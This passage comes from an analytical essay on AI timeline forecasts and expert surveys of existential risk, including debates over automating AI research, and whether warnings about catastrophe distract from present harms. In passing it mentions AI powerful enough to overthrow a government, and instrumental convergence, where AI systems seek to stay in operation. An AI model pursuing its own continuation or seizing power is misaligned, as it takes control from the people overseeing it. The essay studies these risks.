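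They then tried several other methods. Extending recent progress in a straight line gives a superhuman researcher between July and September 2027. Extending Anthropic's records of how much of its research AI does gives late 2027, and extending staff estimates of how much AI helps gives mid-2028. A version of the old model that keeps only the runs matching METR's estimate gives February 2027. The agreement among these results is less impressive because several of them rely on Anthropic's data or its staff's opinions.

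A superhuman researcher would not necessarily lead quickly to superintelligence. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. A doubling without more compute would rule out the strongest claims that experiments limit research, but a shortage of compute could still slow progress later, and new methods might work only in larger training runs.

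In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that it was hard to get normal, humanlike work out of language models (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). Earlier in 2026, he would still have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026).

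He was persuaded by AI's results in mathematics, which include solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that AI has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields. But he thinks this matters less in AI research, because companies mainly want methods that improve models and don't need a theory of why those methods work. A system that tries huge numbers of combinations of known ideas could therefore be very useful. This argument is plausible for ideas that researchers can test in small experiments, but weaker for ideas that need an expensive training run.

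In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader's complaint that people who use AI at work every day see no sign of it. He replies that he has long argued that models are less productive because they learn poorly, and that he doesn't think GPT-6 could automate all office work. His forecast depends on AI automating AI research first.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, whereas Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself rapidly with a fixed supply of chips. Erdil doesn't think current evidence justifies much confidence that it could.

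Kokotajlo and Erdil have both made predictions that people can check at the end of 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence by then, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Erdil's median forecast is 2040, but the 20% chance Erdil gives before 2029 is a reason not to wait. If a safeguard takes 18 months to build, there is a substantial chance on this forecast that it would be needed soon after it was finished. Paul Christiano's near-term estimate is higher. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows development.

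Lifland and colleagues, Davidson, and Patel all cite METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if they had drawn on separate sources. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, several of November's forecasts are too early for the same reason.

### What surveys of experts can show

Prominent forecasters may be more worried than their colleagues, so surveying a larger group is useful. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed people who had published at AI conferences. It contacted 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

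One version of the survey's extinction question asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some people gave very high numbers. If everyone who didn't reply would have said 1%, the mean for the whole group would be only about 3%.

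*Big Picture AI Safety* reports that the survey put the median date for human-level AI at 2047, but the survey is now old and closed before the reasoning models that sped up progress in 2024. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

Who is surveyed can change the answer far more than any new evidence. When researchers put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already. Their answers are also not directly comparable with the earlier group's, because the question asked about "unimpeded" development and was put to them more than two years later.

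*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is a survey on the reasons for these differences. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (10%) responded. About two thirds were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only about ten (9%) were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

Most respondents (77%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". AGI (artificial general intelligence) here meant AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements. Some researchers evidently expect catastrophic risks from systems well short of AGI, or want their colleagues to be concerned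 about risks that they themselves consider far off.

Field found that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying in operation. Field concludes that explaining these ideas better might change minds. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the survey can't show whether the familiarity or the concern came first.

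None of these surveys asked people directly whether they fear present or future models more. The AI Impacts question mentions only future advances. Field writes that the most concerned respondents worried about future superintelligent systems instead of existing failures, but this is an interpretation of their answers to other questions. Two of the 17 safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* addressed the comparison more directly. They stressed that only systems able to pursue goals with enough independence were worth worrying about, and thought a language model by itself was not particularly scary. The interviewer did not ask everyone about this, so the others may have agreed. Companies have since turned language models into agents, which makes that answer less reassuring about present systems than it was in 2024.

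Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied public statements rather than questionnaire responses. They used language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast between 2018 and March 2026. They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for where they differed.

Current facts made up 39% of the premises in these arguments but only 19% of the underlying disagreements. Forecasts made up 11% of the premises and 26% of the disagreements, while claims about cause and effect made up 29% of the premises and 40% of the disagreements. Values played a small part. For instance, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree on the current state of the technology and agree that extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capabilities will grow gradually enough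 for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and the analysis depends on how language models classified their arguments. Still, the result fits the rest of the debate well. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about the first and third premises, and arguing about today's chatbots would do little to settle that.

### Whether fear of future systems distracts from present harms

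The podcast arguments are also slightly relevant to the objection that fear of future systems draws attention away from people harmed today. In the interviews that Koçak and colleagues studied, guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, nearly as many as they reached about employment (120) and human relationships (98) combined. But this doesn't show that guests would have said more about jobs if they had said less about extinction.

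In survey experiments published in *PNAS* in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about catastrophic risks from AI distract people from its immediate harms. They showed people headlines about the catastrophic risks, the immediate harms or the benefits of AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which worried them more to begin with.

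The experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between risks. But they can't show what happens to money or political attention. Both are limited, since a foundation can't spend the same dollar on two risks and a legislature has time for only a few AI bills. The experiments also measured opinions after people had read some headlines, not after years of warnings from famous scientists and company executives.

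Researchers could look for such effects in grant records, news coverage and legislation from before and after the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*. They would have to separate the statement's effect from that of ChatGPT, which had drawn attention to every kind of AI risk a few months earlier. They would also have to consider where any new money came from, because the share of companies' research budgets that Bengio and colleagues wanted for safety and ethical use would mostly come from work on making models more capable.
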